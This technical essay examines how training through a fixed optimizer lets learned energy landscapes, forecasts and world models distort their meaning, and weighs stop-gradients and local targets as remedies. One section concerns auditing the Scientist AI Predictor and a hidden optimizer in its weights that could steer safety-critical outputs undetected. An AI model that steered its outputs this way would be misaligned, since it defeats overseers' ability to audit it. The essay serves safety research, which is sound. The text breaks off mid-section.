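# Training refinement steps with stop-gradients and local targets to prevent landscape shaping

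## Refinement steps, fixed optimizers and learned landscapes

Most neural networks compute an answer in a single pass through a set number of layers. Iterative refinement instead starts from a rough or even random candidate answer and improves it over many small steps, so a hard problem can get more steps than an easy one. Recent systems use it for puzzles, image denoising and language. However, a network trained only on the result of the last step can learn to arrange the earlier steps so that the process ends wherever the training score is good, even when that is no longer what the steps were meant to compute. One proposed fix is to block the training signal from passing between steps and give each step its own target.

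### Refinement steps

Write x for the input, say a Sudoku puzzle, and y(t) for the candidate after t steps. A refinement step is one update:

y(t+1) = f(y(t), x)

The trajectory is the whole sequence from the starting state y(0) to the final answer y(T). The candidate can be a readable answer or a hidden state, which is a list of numbers inside the network that another part decodes into an answer. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) uses hidden states on two puzzle benchmarks, Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI-1. The recursive networks in *Less is More* (2025) feed their hidden features back in as a starting point for up to 16 rounds. The features are meant to settle on the correct solution, but the design doesn't guarantee that they will.

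In those networks, training determines all of f. Other systems write most of f by hand. A network supplies only a function E(y, x), which takes the input and a candidate and returns a single number, and the update is plain gradient descent on that number:

y(t+1) = y(t) − η ∇E(y(t), x)

Here ∇E is the slope of E at the current candidate and η (eta) is the step size. Each step moves the candidate a short way downhill. Training changes only E, so the update rule is a fixed optimizer. Researchers usually call E an energy, and low energy means that a candidate fits the input well. One can also picture E as a landscape in which the height at each possible candidate is its energy.

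Ordinary prediction is a special case. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that if E is the squared distance between the candidate and a network's output, the landscape is a single bowl with that output at its lowest point, so no search is needed. A general landscape can have many valleys, so descent may stop in the wrong one, and the starting point matters a good deal.

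*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) describes models that start with random noise as the candidate prediction and descend a learned energy to reach the final one, such as the next word of a text. Extra steps at test time improved language performance by up to 29%, while a standard transformer (the usual architecture for language models) gained nothing from extra passes.

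Part of the appeal is that E defines what counts as a good answer and the optimizer only searches for one. People can therefore work with E directly. They can add two energies to combine two requirements, for example that a robot's path be physically plausible and that it avoid an obstacle, or they can build known facts about a problem into the form of E. All of this assumes that E has a meaning independent of the optimizer that descends it.

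### Training through the steps, and stopping the gradient

A network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the output was. Backpropagation finds these adjustments by working backward from the loss through the computation, one operation at a time, and calculating how much a small change in each quantity would change the loss.

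In whole-trajectory training, the backward pass runs through all the refinement steps that produced the output. The pass computes how the loss would change if y(T) moved slightly, then how y(T) would have moved if y(T−1) had, and so on back to y(0). The parameters of E act at every step, so their update adds up their effects on the loss across all steps, including the effects that each step has through later ones.

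Gladstone and colleagues train their models in this way. Each step already contains a gradient, so the backward pass has to compute second derivatives, which standard software can do with a reasonable amount of compute. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (2024) calls the method slow and unstable, and proposes supervising the gradient of the energy directly.

A stop-gradient, written sg(·), cuts the backward pass at a chosen point. It hands its input on unchanged, but backpropagation treats the result as a constant. Programmers also call this detaching. The documentation of JAX, a machine-learning library, illustrates it with the square of a number:

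- x² at x = 3 has value 9 and gradient 6.
- sg(x)² at x = 3 has value 9 and gradient 0.

Both lines give the same output, but they can lead to very different training updates. In JAX's tutorial *Higher-order derivatives*, a small model learns to estimate how valuable a situation is. Its target is the observed reward plus its own estimate for the next situation. The update to the three parameters is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2) with a stop-gradient on the target and (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2) without it. The predictions and the size of the error are the same in both cases, but the first parameter moves in the opposite direction.

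In a refinement system, the natural place for a stop-gradient is between steps, or between short segments of steps. *Random Recursive Models* starts each segment from sg(h), where h is the hidden state that the previous segment produced, and applies a loss at the end of every segment, an arrangement known as deep supervision. The gradient of each segment's loss therefore does not flow back through earlier segments.

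Engineers had practical reasons for doing this. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), with T segments and a loss after each, full backpropagation takes on the order of T² computation in total, while detaching between segments keeps the computation proportional to T. *RecRec* (2026), which describes a system for recommending items to users, gives a different reason. Detaching means that a round can only learn to improve its own starting point, "rather than co-adapting with earlier rounds". This is very close to the safety argument for stop-gradients, although the paper's goal is better recommendations.

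### Landscape shaping

A small example shows what co-adaptation can do to a landscape. Suppose the right answer is 1, the starting candidate is 0, and the fixed optimizer takes three steps with η = 0.1. Let the landscape be a bowl,

E(y) = ½k(y − m)²

where training chooses the position m of the lowest point and the steepness k. Each step covers a fraction 0.1k of the remaining distance to the lowest point.

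One landscape that works has m = 1 and k = 10. The first step reaches 1 and the other two stay there. Another has m = 3.69 and k = 1. Its three steps go to 0.37, 0.70 and 1.00, so the run ends on the right answer but partway down a slope. A loss on the final answer is zero for both, so whole-trajectory training doesn't favour either. But in the second landscape, 3.69 is the best answer and 1 is a fairly poor one. After thirty steps instead of three, the optimizer would end near 3.53.

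The second case is landscape shaping, in which training changes the landscape so that the fixed optimizer ends where the training loss is low, even though the landscape no longer represents the stated objective. Training can do little of this when the landscape is a bowl with two adjustable numbers, but it can do far more when a large network defines the landscape, because the network can give it a different shape for every input.

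Both landscapes suit this particular optimizer, but with a step size of 0.3, each step in the k = 10 bowl would move the candidate further from 1. So a fit between landscape and optimizer doesn't by itself amount to landscape shaping. That depends on whether the low regions still correspond to the answers that should score well under the objective.

Researchers have known about the effect for years, and some have welcomed it. In *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017) trained energies by backpropagating through gradient descent, and considered it an advantage that this tuned the energy precisely to one minimization procedure. They found it important to use the same number of steps in training and at test time, and some of their experiments did well with only three. With so few steps, they wrote, "we lose the contract" that the procedure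 is minimizing the energy at all, but they thought this might be acceptable if the predictions were accurate. That seems right to me as engineering if accurate predictions are the only goal.

 It is much less comfortable for anyone who needs to know what the energy means.

Papers on energy-based models often use "shaping the landscape" to mean ordinary, wanted learning, which can be misleading here. Dai and Du write in their introduction that learning shapes the energy landscape, and it should. In maximum-likelihood training, for example, each update lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples that the model currently produces, with a stop-gradient on the sampling. Low energy then indicates resemblance to the data, whichever optimizer later descends the landscape. The "energy landscape regularization" of Gladstone and colleagues is also wanted shaping. It includes randomly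 varying the step size and the number of steps during training. The bowl with its lowest point at 3.69 would do badly under this training because it gives the right answer only after exactly three steps of one size.

### Why the meaning of the objective matters

Landscape shaping is a minor problem in a Sudoku solver, where anyone can check the answer. It matters more when people rely on the objective to understand what a system is doing. One way to build a capable system without hidden goals is to write down what it should compute and let a simple, known optimizer search for it. An auditor can then use the objective and the update rule to work out what the system is searching for. That inference fails if the learned function no longer measures what its label describes, and the auditor can't detect this by reading the code.

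The Scientist AI design depends on this kind of reasoning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a non-agentic system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 gets 0.05. The correct output is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior and a fixed body of data. Computing it exactly is usually impossible because it requires summing over every unstated possibility. Judging from wet grass whether it rained, for example, also means weighing sprinklers, sleet and much else. The design therefore uses amortized inference, which trains a network to answer probabilistic queries directly,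 so that most of the computation happens during training and each later query needs little. On a small scale, *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) uses a single network to approximate posteriors for many different statistical models, with much less test-time computation than standard sampling. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the design, in which a second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate, and any goal-directed behaviour belongs in explicit, auditable code outside the Predictor.

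Amortized answers are approximate, and the 2025 proposal suggests refining them with further computation at run time. It compares this to tree search in the Go program AlphaGo and to chains of thought in language models, and does not commit to gradient descent on an energy. But the same training question arises for any multi-step procedure with a learned part. If the gradient of a loss on the final probability flows back through every step, training rewards early steps for their effect on later steps.

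This is not yet agency. The 2026 paper forbids training signals that depend on the consequences of deploying the Predictor's answers, which do not include the effect of one internal step on the next. The concern is that training on this effect gives a network practice in choosing outputs for their influence on another process, inside a system that, according to its safety case, only estimates probabilities. Bengio and colleagues discuss how an optimizer hidden in the Predictor's weights could give coherent explanations while steering safety-critical outputs, though they argue that training is unlikely to produce one.

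The proposed remedy is to train each refinement step against a local target, which can be computed without running the later steps, and to place a stop-gradient between steps so that no step gets credit for what later steps do with its output. In the bowl example, a local target might require each step to cover a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. The landscape with its lowest point at 3.69 misses this target on the first step, which goes to 0.37 instead of 0.10. A bowl with m = 1 and k = 1 meets the target at every step, but its candidate has only reached 0.27 after three steps.

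Stop-gradients and local targets can prevent training from shaping the landscape, but still leave the system with a worse answer after the same number of refinement steps. Whether they are worth using depends on whether cutting the gradient blocks steering or only one route to it, how much capability is lost, and whether anyone can detect a trained network steering its optimizer.

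## What training through the whole optimizer rewards

A loss on the final answer does not depend directly on where the landscape's lowest point is. The consequences are visible with a single refinement step.

### A bowl and one step

Take the bowl-shaped landscape again, now with a for its steepness and b for the position of its lowest point:

E(y) = a(y − b)²/2

As before, the candidate starts at 0, the step size is 0.1 and the right answer is 1. The slope at 0 is −ab, so one step of gradient descent moves the candidate to 0.1ab.

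If a is fixed at 1, training can only change b, and the loss is (0.1b − 1)². The landscape's lowest point is the right answer when b = 1. At that value, the first step only reaches 0.1, so the loss is 0.81 and its gradient with respect to b is −0.18. Training therefore raises b until it reaches 10, where the step ends exactly on 1 and the loss is zero.

If the optimizer then runs for longer, it moves away from the right answer, reaching 1.9 after two steps and 6.5 after ten, and tending to 10. The honest landscape leads to the right answer, but the optimizer needs 44 steps to come within 1% of it. A loss on the first step can't distinguish a landscape that leads slowly to the right answer from one that leads to a wrong answer.

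The distortion shrinks if training uses more steps. With T steps and a = 1, the loss is zero at b = 1/(1 − 0.9^T):

| Steps in training | Learned lowest point b |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 44 | 1.01 |

This is why *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), which covers learned energies for reconstructing images, requires enough steps for the descent to converge. But the memory needed for backpropagation grows linearly with the number of steps, so people often stop well before convergence.

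If training can change a as well, every pair with ab = 10 has zero loss, including the undistorted landscape (a = 10, b = 1) and a distorted one (a = 1, b = 10). As in the earlier three-step example, the starting values therefore determine which solution training finds. From a = b = 1, the two gradients stay equal and both numbers rise to 3.16, so the lowest point ends up at more than three times the correct value. A stop-gradient between steps would not help because there is only one step.

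Varying the starting candidate helps. Suppose half the training runs start at 0 and half start at 1. The landscape with b = 10 would move the second group from 1 to 1.9, which adds to the loss. If training can adjust both a and b, only the honest landscape takes both groups to the right answer. If a stays at 1, no value of b works for both groups, and the best compromise is b = 5.5.

Some of these distortions are harmless shortcuts that change the learned function only where it doesn't affect the result. Overfitting to a step budget is more serious, because the answer is right after the usual number of steps and wrong after others. The word "steering" fits best when the learned function gives false values and those values move the optimizer to the rewarded result. The bowl with b = 10 overfits to a budget of one step by putting its lowest point in the wrong place.

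### Overfitting to a number of steps

Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, trained larger landscapes in much the same way. Their method, IREM, learns tasks such as adding vectors, inverting matrices and finding shortest paths through a network of points. It starts from random noise, takes five gradient steps, and penalizes the squared distance between the result and the correct solution. IREM uses the fifth candidate in place of the landscape's lowest point, the ideal target for the penalty, because finding the lowest point for every training example would take too much computation. Du and colleagues warned that the fifth candidate may be far from the lowest point, and that extra steps at test time can then make the answer worse.

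Their remedy is a replay buffer, which stores candidates from earlier runs. Some training runs start from noise, and others from a stored candidate that has already had at least five steps. As with the second group of runs in the bowl example, a landscape that carries a good answer past its target now incurs a loss. On the shortest-path task, the buffer reduced the error from 0.0491 to 0.0287. Keeping the buffer but sending the gradient back through only the last step gave an error of 0.0274 and needed about a third of the memory.

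In the resulting landscapes, a candidate's energy tracked its distance from the correct solution well on the vector and matrix tasks. Models trained with five steps on networks of up to 10 points could also solve networks of 30 by taking more steps. But these are observations about particular tasks. As Dai and Du note, IREM sets a target for where the optimizer stops but not for the energy itself, and training on a limited number of steps doesn't guarantee that longer runs will improve the answer.

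IREM also offers an example of a probably harmless adaptation. Du and colleagues varied the step size in training from 10 to 1,000, and the error on difficult additions changed only from 0.0021 to 0.0025. The network probably scaled its energy up or down to suit the step size. Multiplying an energy by a positive constant doesn't move its lowest point, so the scaling doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to know which answer scores best.

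Overfitting to a step budget is clearer in image reconstruction. Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, studied networks that imitate a short run of an optimizer, typically five to ten steps, with a learned part inside each step. Image quality dropped sharply when they ran such a network for a different number of steps than in training. They instead applied the loss to the point where the process stops changing. In the bowl example that point is b itself, so the loss would lead directly to b = 1. Running their networks for more steps could then improve an image.

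Results can also get worse after extra steps because the objective is imperfect, so a decline alone doesn't show landscape shaping. In *An Optimal Control Approach to Early Stopping Variational Methods for Image Restoration*, Effland, Kobler and colleagues (2019) learned an image energy together with the time at which descent should stop. The learned stopping time was always finite, even when training was free to make it longer. They attribute this to their family of energies, which can't capture everything about natural images, so the image with the lowest energy isn't the best one. They found the same pattern with a simple hand-written energy for removing noise. At its best setting, image quality peaked after 26 steps, and further steps smoothed away fine texture. That energy wasn't trained through an optimizer, so the decline came entirely from an imperfect objective.

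Whole-trajectory training is still used. For energy-based models that are meant to benefit from extra steps, Gladstone and colleagues recommend removing the detach operations between steps, applying the loss only at the end and adding a replay buffer. Both they and *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) vary the length of descent, and *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) suggests combining this with random starting points to stabilize training. These measures discourage fitting the landscape to one exact number of steps, but they do much less to constrain its values in regions that training runs rarely visit.

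### What MuZero's model leaves out

MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess and video games, shows how large the errors in such regions can be. It plans with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. Earlier systems of this type used the game's actual rules to work out where each move leads. MuZero instead learns a model that takes a hidden state and a move and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.

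During training, MuZero's model runs forward for a few moves. The loss compares its predicted rewards, its estimates of how good each position is, and its suggested moves with targets from recorded play and the tree search. The gradient flows back through all the modelled moves but not through the search, so MuZero is only a partial parallel to landscape shaping. Its standard loss doesn't require a hidden state to represent the true board position, as long as the predictions made from it are useful.

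He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well this works in two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the video game Breakout. The model predicted total reward almost perfectly over short horizons for the moves that MuZero tended to make, but the errors grew over longer horizons. Its predictions were clearly worse for sequences of moves that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies (rules for choosing moves) that the same agent learned later.

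He and colleagues then ran the search without the learned move suggestions that normally guide it. This worked when the search used the environment's true rules, but with the learned model it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole. The suggestions usually hide much of this weakness by keeping the search close to familiar moves, where the model is accurate. So although MuZero plays well with its model, the model is unreliable for predicting what would happen under a different policy.

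A second study, *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024), trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game. The model was trained on predictions up to five moves ahead. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded images stayed roughly right well beyond that, but in three Atari games they deteriorated badly, and balls and other small moving objects blurred or disappeared. Planning compensated for many of these errors, but very large search trees could make play worse. Training with the decoder also pushed the hidden states to represent the real game, so those of a standard MuZero model may well be less faithful.

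These results suggest overfitting to a horizon and to familiar behaviour. The errors are largest where training provided the least evidence, and neither study shows the model producing inaccurate outputs in familiar situations that serve to direct the search, so calling this steering would be too strong.

MuZero's type of loss can also have a systematic bias that more data would not remove. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that this loss can favour a wrong model when the model samples its predictions at random. Suppose a move leads to a situation worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. A correct model draws 0 or 1 at random and disagrees with the real outcome half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a situation worth 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, so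 training favours it even though that situation never occurs.

Models that make a single fixed prediction avoid this problem, and most MuZero-style systems use them. For stochastic models, Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of the extra variance. The bias comes from comparing two random draws, so it can arise even when no early step influences a later one. It still matters for a system that should report its uncertainty accurately, because a model can get the average values right with the wrong distribution.

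### Forecasts trained through a solver

Decision-focused learning comes closer to steering. It applies to problems in which a network predicts some unknown quantities, such as travel times or stock returns, and a fixed solver uses them to choose a route or a portfolio. The ordinary approach trains the network to predict accurately. Decision-focused learning trains it to reduce decision regret, which is how much worse the chosen decision turns out than the best decision in hindsight. For costs c, predicted costs ĉ and a solver w*, the regret is:

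c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

The predicted costs define the objective that the solver minimizes, much as a learned energy defines the landscape for gradient descent.

A small example from Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, shows why someone would train this way. One route always costs 1, and the other's cost depends on conditions x, such as the weather. The driver should switch routes at about x = 1. The straight line that fits the data best overall puts the switch at x = 4, while a line that fits much worse puts it in the right place. The worse forecast gives better decisions because the driver's choice depends only on where the predicted costs cross.

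The conflict arises because a straight line can't fit the true costs. According to Liu, decision-focused training can do better when the model is too simple for the data. When the model can represent the truth, ordinary training can learn more efficiently, because decisions discard much of the information in each observation.

Stock portfolios provide a more realistic test. In *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024) trained forecasts of stock returns through a standard optimizer that balances expected return against risk. Their training loss combined decision regret with prediction error, and they varied the share that came from regret. On Dow Jones stocks, regret fell as that share rose, but prediction error increased steeply. The forecasts became too high for the stocks that the optimizer bought and too low for those it left out. They describe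 these biases as "features, not flaws".

Training on regret alone also stopped the optimizer from diversifying. When it could put everything into one stock, it always did so with these forecasts. With accuracy-trained forecasts, it held 1.4 to 4.0 stocks on average, and more at higher levels of risk aversion. Training on regret alone was not clearly good for investors either. At one level of risk aversion, the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) was 0.53 with accuracy training, 0.64 with regret alone, and 1.30 with an equal mix of the two losses. A mix usually gave the best results, so keeping the forecasts partly tied to data often improved the decisions too.

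Much of the distortion is possible because regret doesn't penalize errors that leave the decision unchanged. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of smooth problems, the gradient of the regret is the prediction error, rescaled and without the components that the solver's constraints make irrelevant. For example, portfolio weights must add up to 100%, so adding five percentage points to every stock's forecast return doesn't change the portfolio. Likewise, once a forecast is high enough to give a stock its maximum weight, raising it further has no effect. Such errors still matter to a person who wants to know what a stock will return. The paper also points out that accuracy and good decisions don't inherently conflict, since a perfect forecast has zero regret.

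In *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, Wang and Hasuike (2026) trained a linear forecasting model with a common substitute for the regret loss and tested it on data from 2020 to 2026. In the run they plotted, its monthly forecasts varied far more than actual returns or the forecasts of a model trained for accuracy. They concluded that the outputs are better understood as "decision-inducing scores" than as calibrated predictions.

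Their optimizer included a penalty for risk and a charge for trading, both of which should discourage drastic changes. But average monthly turnover was between 84% and 96%. On the Dow Jones stocks, it stayed at about 95% even when the weight on risk rose from 0.1 to 50. One possible reason is that training through the optimizer let the model offset a heavier penalty with larger forecasts. Another is that the training target was the best portfolio in hindsight, which may itself change a lot from month to month.

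"Steering" is a fair description here, at least in a limited sense, because the forecasts are inaccurate and their exaggerated differences move the optimizer. There is no sign of a hidden goal, since the designers chose a training loss that rewards better decisions. But the optimizer no longer receives estimates of returns, even though its code still contains the risk penalty exactly as the designers wrote it.

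## What a stop-gradient removes and what it leaves

The forecasts in those portfolio experiments drifted away from real returns because the training gradient reached them through the optimizer. A stop-gradient between refinement steps may not prevent this, because it removes only certain terms from the gradient, and the remaining terms can still push training toward a distorted landscape.

### The gradient as a sum over steps

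Let L be the loss on the final state y(T), and θ the parameters that every step shares. In whole-trajectory training, the gradient has one term for each step:

dL/dθ = Σ L′ · J(T) · J(T−1) ··· J(t+1) · D(t), summed over t = 1, ..., T

Here L′ is the effect of the final state on the loss. D(t) is the direct effect of the parameters on the output of step t, with the incoming state held fixed. J(s) is the Jacobian of step s, which measures how a small change in the state entering that step changes the state leaving it. The gradient multiplies each step's direct effect by the Jacobians of all later steps, so the last step's term has none. *Truncate or Not?* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the gradient in this form for looped transformers, which are language models that run the same block of layers several times.

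The Jacobians give an early step credit for how its output affects later steps. For gradient descent on an energy, J is 1 minus the step size times the curvature. In the bowl with a = 1 and a step size of 0.1, J is 0.9 and the direct effect of b is 0.1. In a two-step run, the first step contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second contributes 0.10, so the final state moves by 0.19 for each unit change in b.

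A stop-gradient on a state sets one Jacobian to zero in the backward pass, which removes every gradient term that contains that Jacobian. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect in its truncated networks as a limit on how training assigns credit over time.

The table shows what each training scheme keeps. Its last column gives b, the position of the bowl's lowest point learned under each scheme, for two steps, a = 1 and a right answer of 1.

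| Scheme | Where the loss applies | What the gradient keeps | Learned b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory training | Final state | All T terms, with all their Jacobians | 5.26 |
| Truncated training | Final state | Terms of the last B steps, with the Jacobians between them | 5.26 |
| One-step gradient | Final state, ideally once the steps have settled | Only the last step's direct effect | 5.26 |
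| Deep supervision with detached states | State after each segment | For each segment's loss, only terms from that segment | 6.90 |
| Local target for the slope | Slope at each state | Each step's direct effect on its own loss, with no Jacobians between steps | 1 |

Only the last scheme learns the honest landscape, although three others also block part of the gradient.

### Truncation can leave the solution unchanged

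After two steps the bowl's final state is 0.19b, so the loss is (0.19b − 1)². Whole-trajectory training follows the gradient 2(0.19b − 1) × 0.19, which is zero at b = 5.26. Truncating the gradient to the last step changes the final factor from 0.19 to 0.10. This roughly halves each update, but the gradient is still zero only when the final state equals 1, so training still ends at b = 5.26.

Both steps use the same b, so raising b to improve the second step also moves the first step's output closer to 1. The loss falls further than the truncated gradient predicts, because that gradient omits b's effect through the first step.

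A landscape that brings every training example to the right answer has zero gradient with or without truncation. The truncated and full gradients point in somewhat different directions, so truncation can affect which of these landscapes training finds, or which compromise it reaches when no landscape fits every example. But truncation doesn't give a distorted landscape a higher loss than an undistorted one.

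The missing part of the gradient can be very large. In *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, Merin (2026) measured it in nine looped language models as a fraction of the full gradient's size. In Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, keeping only the last of 32 loops lost 90% of the gradient, and keeping the last eight lost 36%. The bowl would lose similar amounts over 32 steps, 90% and 41%. Other models differed widely. Keeping four of eight loops lost only 1.5% in a small converted model, while keeping two of four lost 81% in Ouro, whose backward signal grows from loop to loop instead of fading.

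These percentages describe a trained model at one moment, and they fell with further training in three of four models. Merin also couldn't show that they predict how much truncation hurts better than simple rules that need no measurement. They would be an even worse guide to how much truncation prevents landscape shaping, since discarding 90% of the gradient in the bowl doesn't prevent any.

The effect of a stop-gradient also depends on which component it protects. *LEF-JEPA* (2026) describes an image model in which an encoder turns pictures into internal features and a learned energy refines them over several steps. Stop-gradients prevent the encoder from also being trained through the unrolled refinement steps. The energy's parameters still receive a gradient through those steps, so the energy can adapt to the optimizer that performs the refinement.

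### The one-step gradient

There is a mathematical reason to expect that even a gradient through one step will train a network well. Suppose the steps settle at a fixed point y\*, a state that another step would leave unchanged:

y\* = f(y\*, x)

A change in the parameters moves y\* directly, by D, and also indirectly, because the step receives a different y\* as its input. The total effect must therefore satisfy:

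dy\*/dθ = J · dy\*/dθ + D, so dy\*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ D

where I is the identity matrix (the number 1 in the bowl). This follows from the implicit function theorem, which *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) used to train networks at their fixed points without storing the steps that led there. The inverse also expands into a series:

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + ...

The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, I. In code, this means running all steps but the last under a stop-gradient. For the bowl, descent settles at y\* = b, so the true effect of b on y\* is 1. The full series gives 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 1, while the one-step gradient gives 0.1, which has the right sign but is ten times too small.

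*One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter, 2023) gives a bound on this error. If each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most ρ < 1, and the direct effect D is at most a constant C, the error at the fixed point is at most ρC/(1 − ρ). In the bowl example, ρ is 0.9 and C is 0.1, so the bound is 0.9 × 0.1/0.1 = 0.9, which equals the actual error. The one-step gradient is therefore a good approximation for fast optimizers and a poor one for slow optimizers. With a = 10, a single step reaches the lowest point, so ρ is zero and the one-step gradient is exact.

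A gradient of the wrong size can still reduce the loss. Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues (2021), in *JFB*, proved when this happens for the one-step gradient, which they call Jacobian-free backpropagation. Their main condition is that the step is a contraction, meaning that for some γ below 1 and all states u and v,

‖f(u, x) − f(v, x)‖ ≤ γ‖u − v‖

The theorem requires every step to move any two candidates closer together. It also requires smooth functions and limits how unevenly the parameters can affect the state in different directions. The matrix of direct effects, multiplied by its transpose, must have a condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue) of at most 1/γ. Under these conditions, the one-step gradient gives a descent direction for the end-to-end loss, so a small enough update lowers it. This also holds if the optimizer stops before reaching the fixed point,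 provided it gets close enough.

The limit on unevenness is tight for slow optimizers. At γ = 0.9 the ratio can't exceed 1.11, a limit that a large network would rarely meet by chance. Wu Fung and colleagues didn't enforce it and still trained image classifiers successfully. On the CIFAR-10 image set, a pass through the training data took 147 seconds with their method, compared with 531 seconds with the full fixed-point gradient. Accuracy was also higher, but the two networks differed in their use of batch normalization, a standard way to stabilize training.

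Contraction is a strong assumption for a learned energy. Gradient descent on a bowl of steepness a is a contraction only if the step size is below 2/a, which is why a step size of 0.3 failed in the earlier example, where a was 10. A contraction also has only one fixed point, so a landscape with several valleys can't satisfy the condition everywhere. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) assumes only a local version of this condition. If descent ends near a minimum where the landscape curves upward in every direction, the error from keeping K steps shrinks exponentially with K.

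*On the Convergence of Jacobian-Free Backpropagation for Optimal Control Problems* (Gelphman, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory from single examples to training on random batches. It proved that the updates converge to stationary points of the expected end-to-end objective, where the full gradient is zero. The proof again assumes contraction, and it also assumes limits on how much the gradients vary between examples.

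These theorems justify truncating the gradient to save memory. They give much less support to the idea that truncation prevents landscape shaping, since they prove that following the truncated gradient still reduces the end-to-end loss. Convergence itself does help. A loss at the fixed point, the remedy that Gilton and colleagues used for image reconstruction, leads to b = 1, and the one-step gradient is enough to get there. But steepness doesn't affect where descent settles, so the loss doesn't constrain a or the rest of the landscape.

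It is doubtful that practical systems converge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, use the fixed-point argument to justify a one-step gradient. Their model, HRM, solves puzzles with two recurrent modules, a fast one for detailed computation and a slow one for overall planning. They designed the planning module to settle slowly so that later steps still do useful work. *Less is More* objects that HRM runs only four updates without gradients before assuming a fixed point. Even in the longer run that Wang and colleagues plotted, the states were still changing noticeably.

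*Less is More* instead proposes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which drops the fixed-point assumption. TRM runs two rounds of updates without gradients, then backpropagates through all of a third round, which contains six updates to a working state and one to the answer. Earlier updates in that round therefore again receive gradient for their effect on later ones.

*Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) takes the opposite approach by adding training losses that push the hidden state towards a stable equilibrium. Xiong and colleagues note that looped language models may not get near a fixed point in a handful of loops, in which case the discarded terms may not be small. The theory also bounds the error of a single gradient, but nobody knows how that error accumulates over a training run.

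### Does detaching stop co-adaptation?

HRM and TRM also use deep supervision. If the argument in *RecRec* is right, detaching the state between segments means each segment can only learn to improve the state it receives.

The bowl allows a direct test. Let each step be its own segment, with a loss of (y(1) − 1)² after the first and (y(2) − 1)² after the second. With y(1) detached, the combined gradient is proportional to

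(0.1b − 1) + (0.19b − 1)

This is zero at b = 6.90, which is further from the right answer than the 5.26 that whole-trajectory training gives. Without detaching, the same two losses would give b = 6.29, so the stop-gradient makes this landscape slightly worse.

This happens because a single step covers only a tenth of the distance to the lowest point. The first step starts from 0 and would need b = 10 to reach 1. The second starts from 0.69 and would need b = 3.79. Both steps use the same landscape, so training settles on the average, 6.90. No gradient passes between the steps, but each step's loss is still smallest when the lowest point lies beyond the right answer.

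Some steps also fail to improve the state they receive. The first step moves the candidate from 0 to 0.69. The second moves it to 1.31, which is just as far from 1, and a third would move it to 1.87.

Giving each step its own landscape doesn't solve the problem. The simpler training mode of Gladstone and colleagues detaches between optimization steps, can apply a loss after each one, and can use different landscapes for different steps. In the bowl example, the first step would then learn b = 10 and the second b = 1. The first step would reach the right answer and the second would stay there, so both losses would be zero. The first landscape's minimum would still be ten times too far out, even though no gradient passed between the steps.

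The argument in *RecRec* works better for a more flexible network. If training can also adjust a, the only bowl with zero loss after both steps is a = 10, b = 1. It has the right lowest point and moves any candidate there in one step, so it improves whatever it receives. With a loss only on the second state, many distorted bowls would also have zero loss. Supervising more than one state rules these out, and would do so even if the gradient flowed freely between the steps.

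The experiments in *RecRec* don't separate these effects either. The system trains with three rounds of three steps. On three of four datasets, recommendations kept improving slightly beyond nine steps and were best at 12 to 16. On the fourth, quality levelled off after about four steps and then declined. This fits the idea that rounds learn a reusable improvement, but the paper never compares detached rounds with connected ones. It removes other components, such as the gate that controls how much each step changes the answer. Detaching does remove one route for co-adaptation, but neither the bowl nor these experiments show that it is enough to prevent landscape shaping.

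### Supervising the slope

In all the schemes so far, the loss asks where the candidate ends up. A different loss can ask whether the landscape is correct at the candidate's current position. For an honest bowl with a = 1 and its lowest point at 1, the slope at any y should be y − 1. The learned slope is y − b, so the error is

(y − b) − (y − 1) = 1 − b

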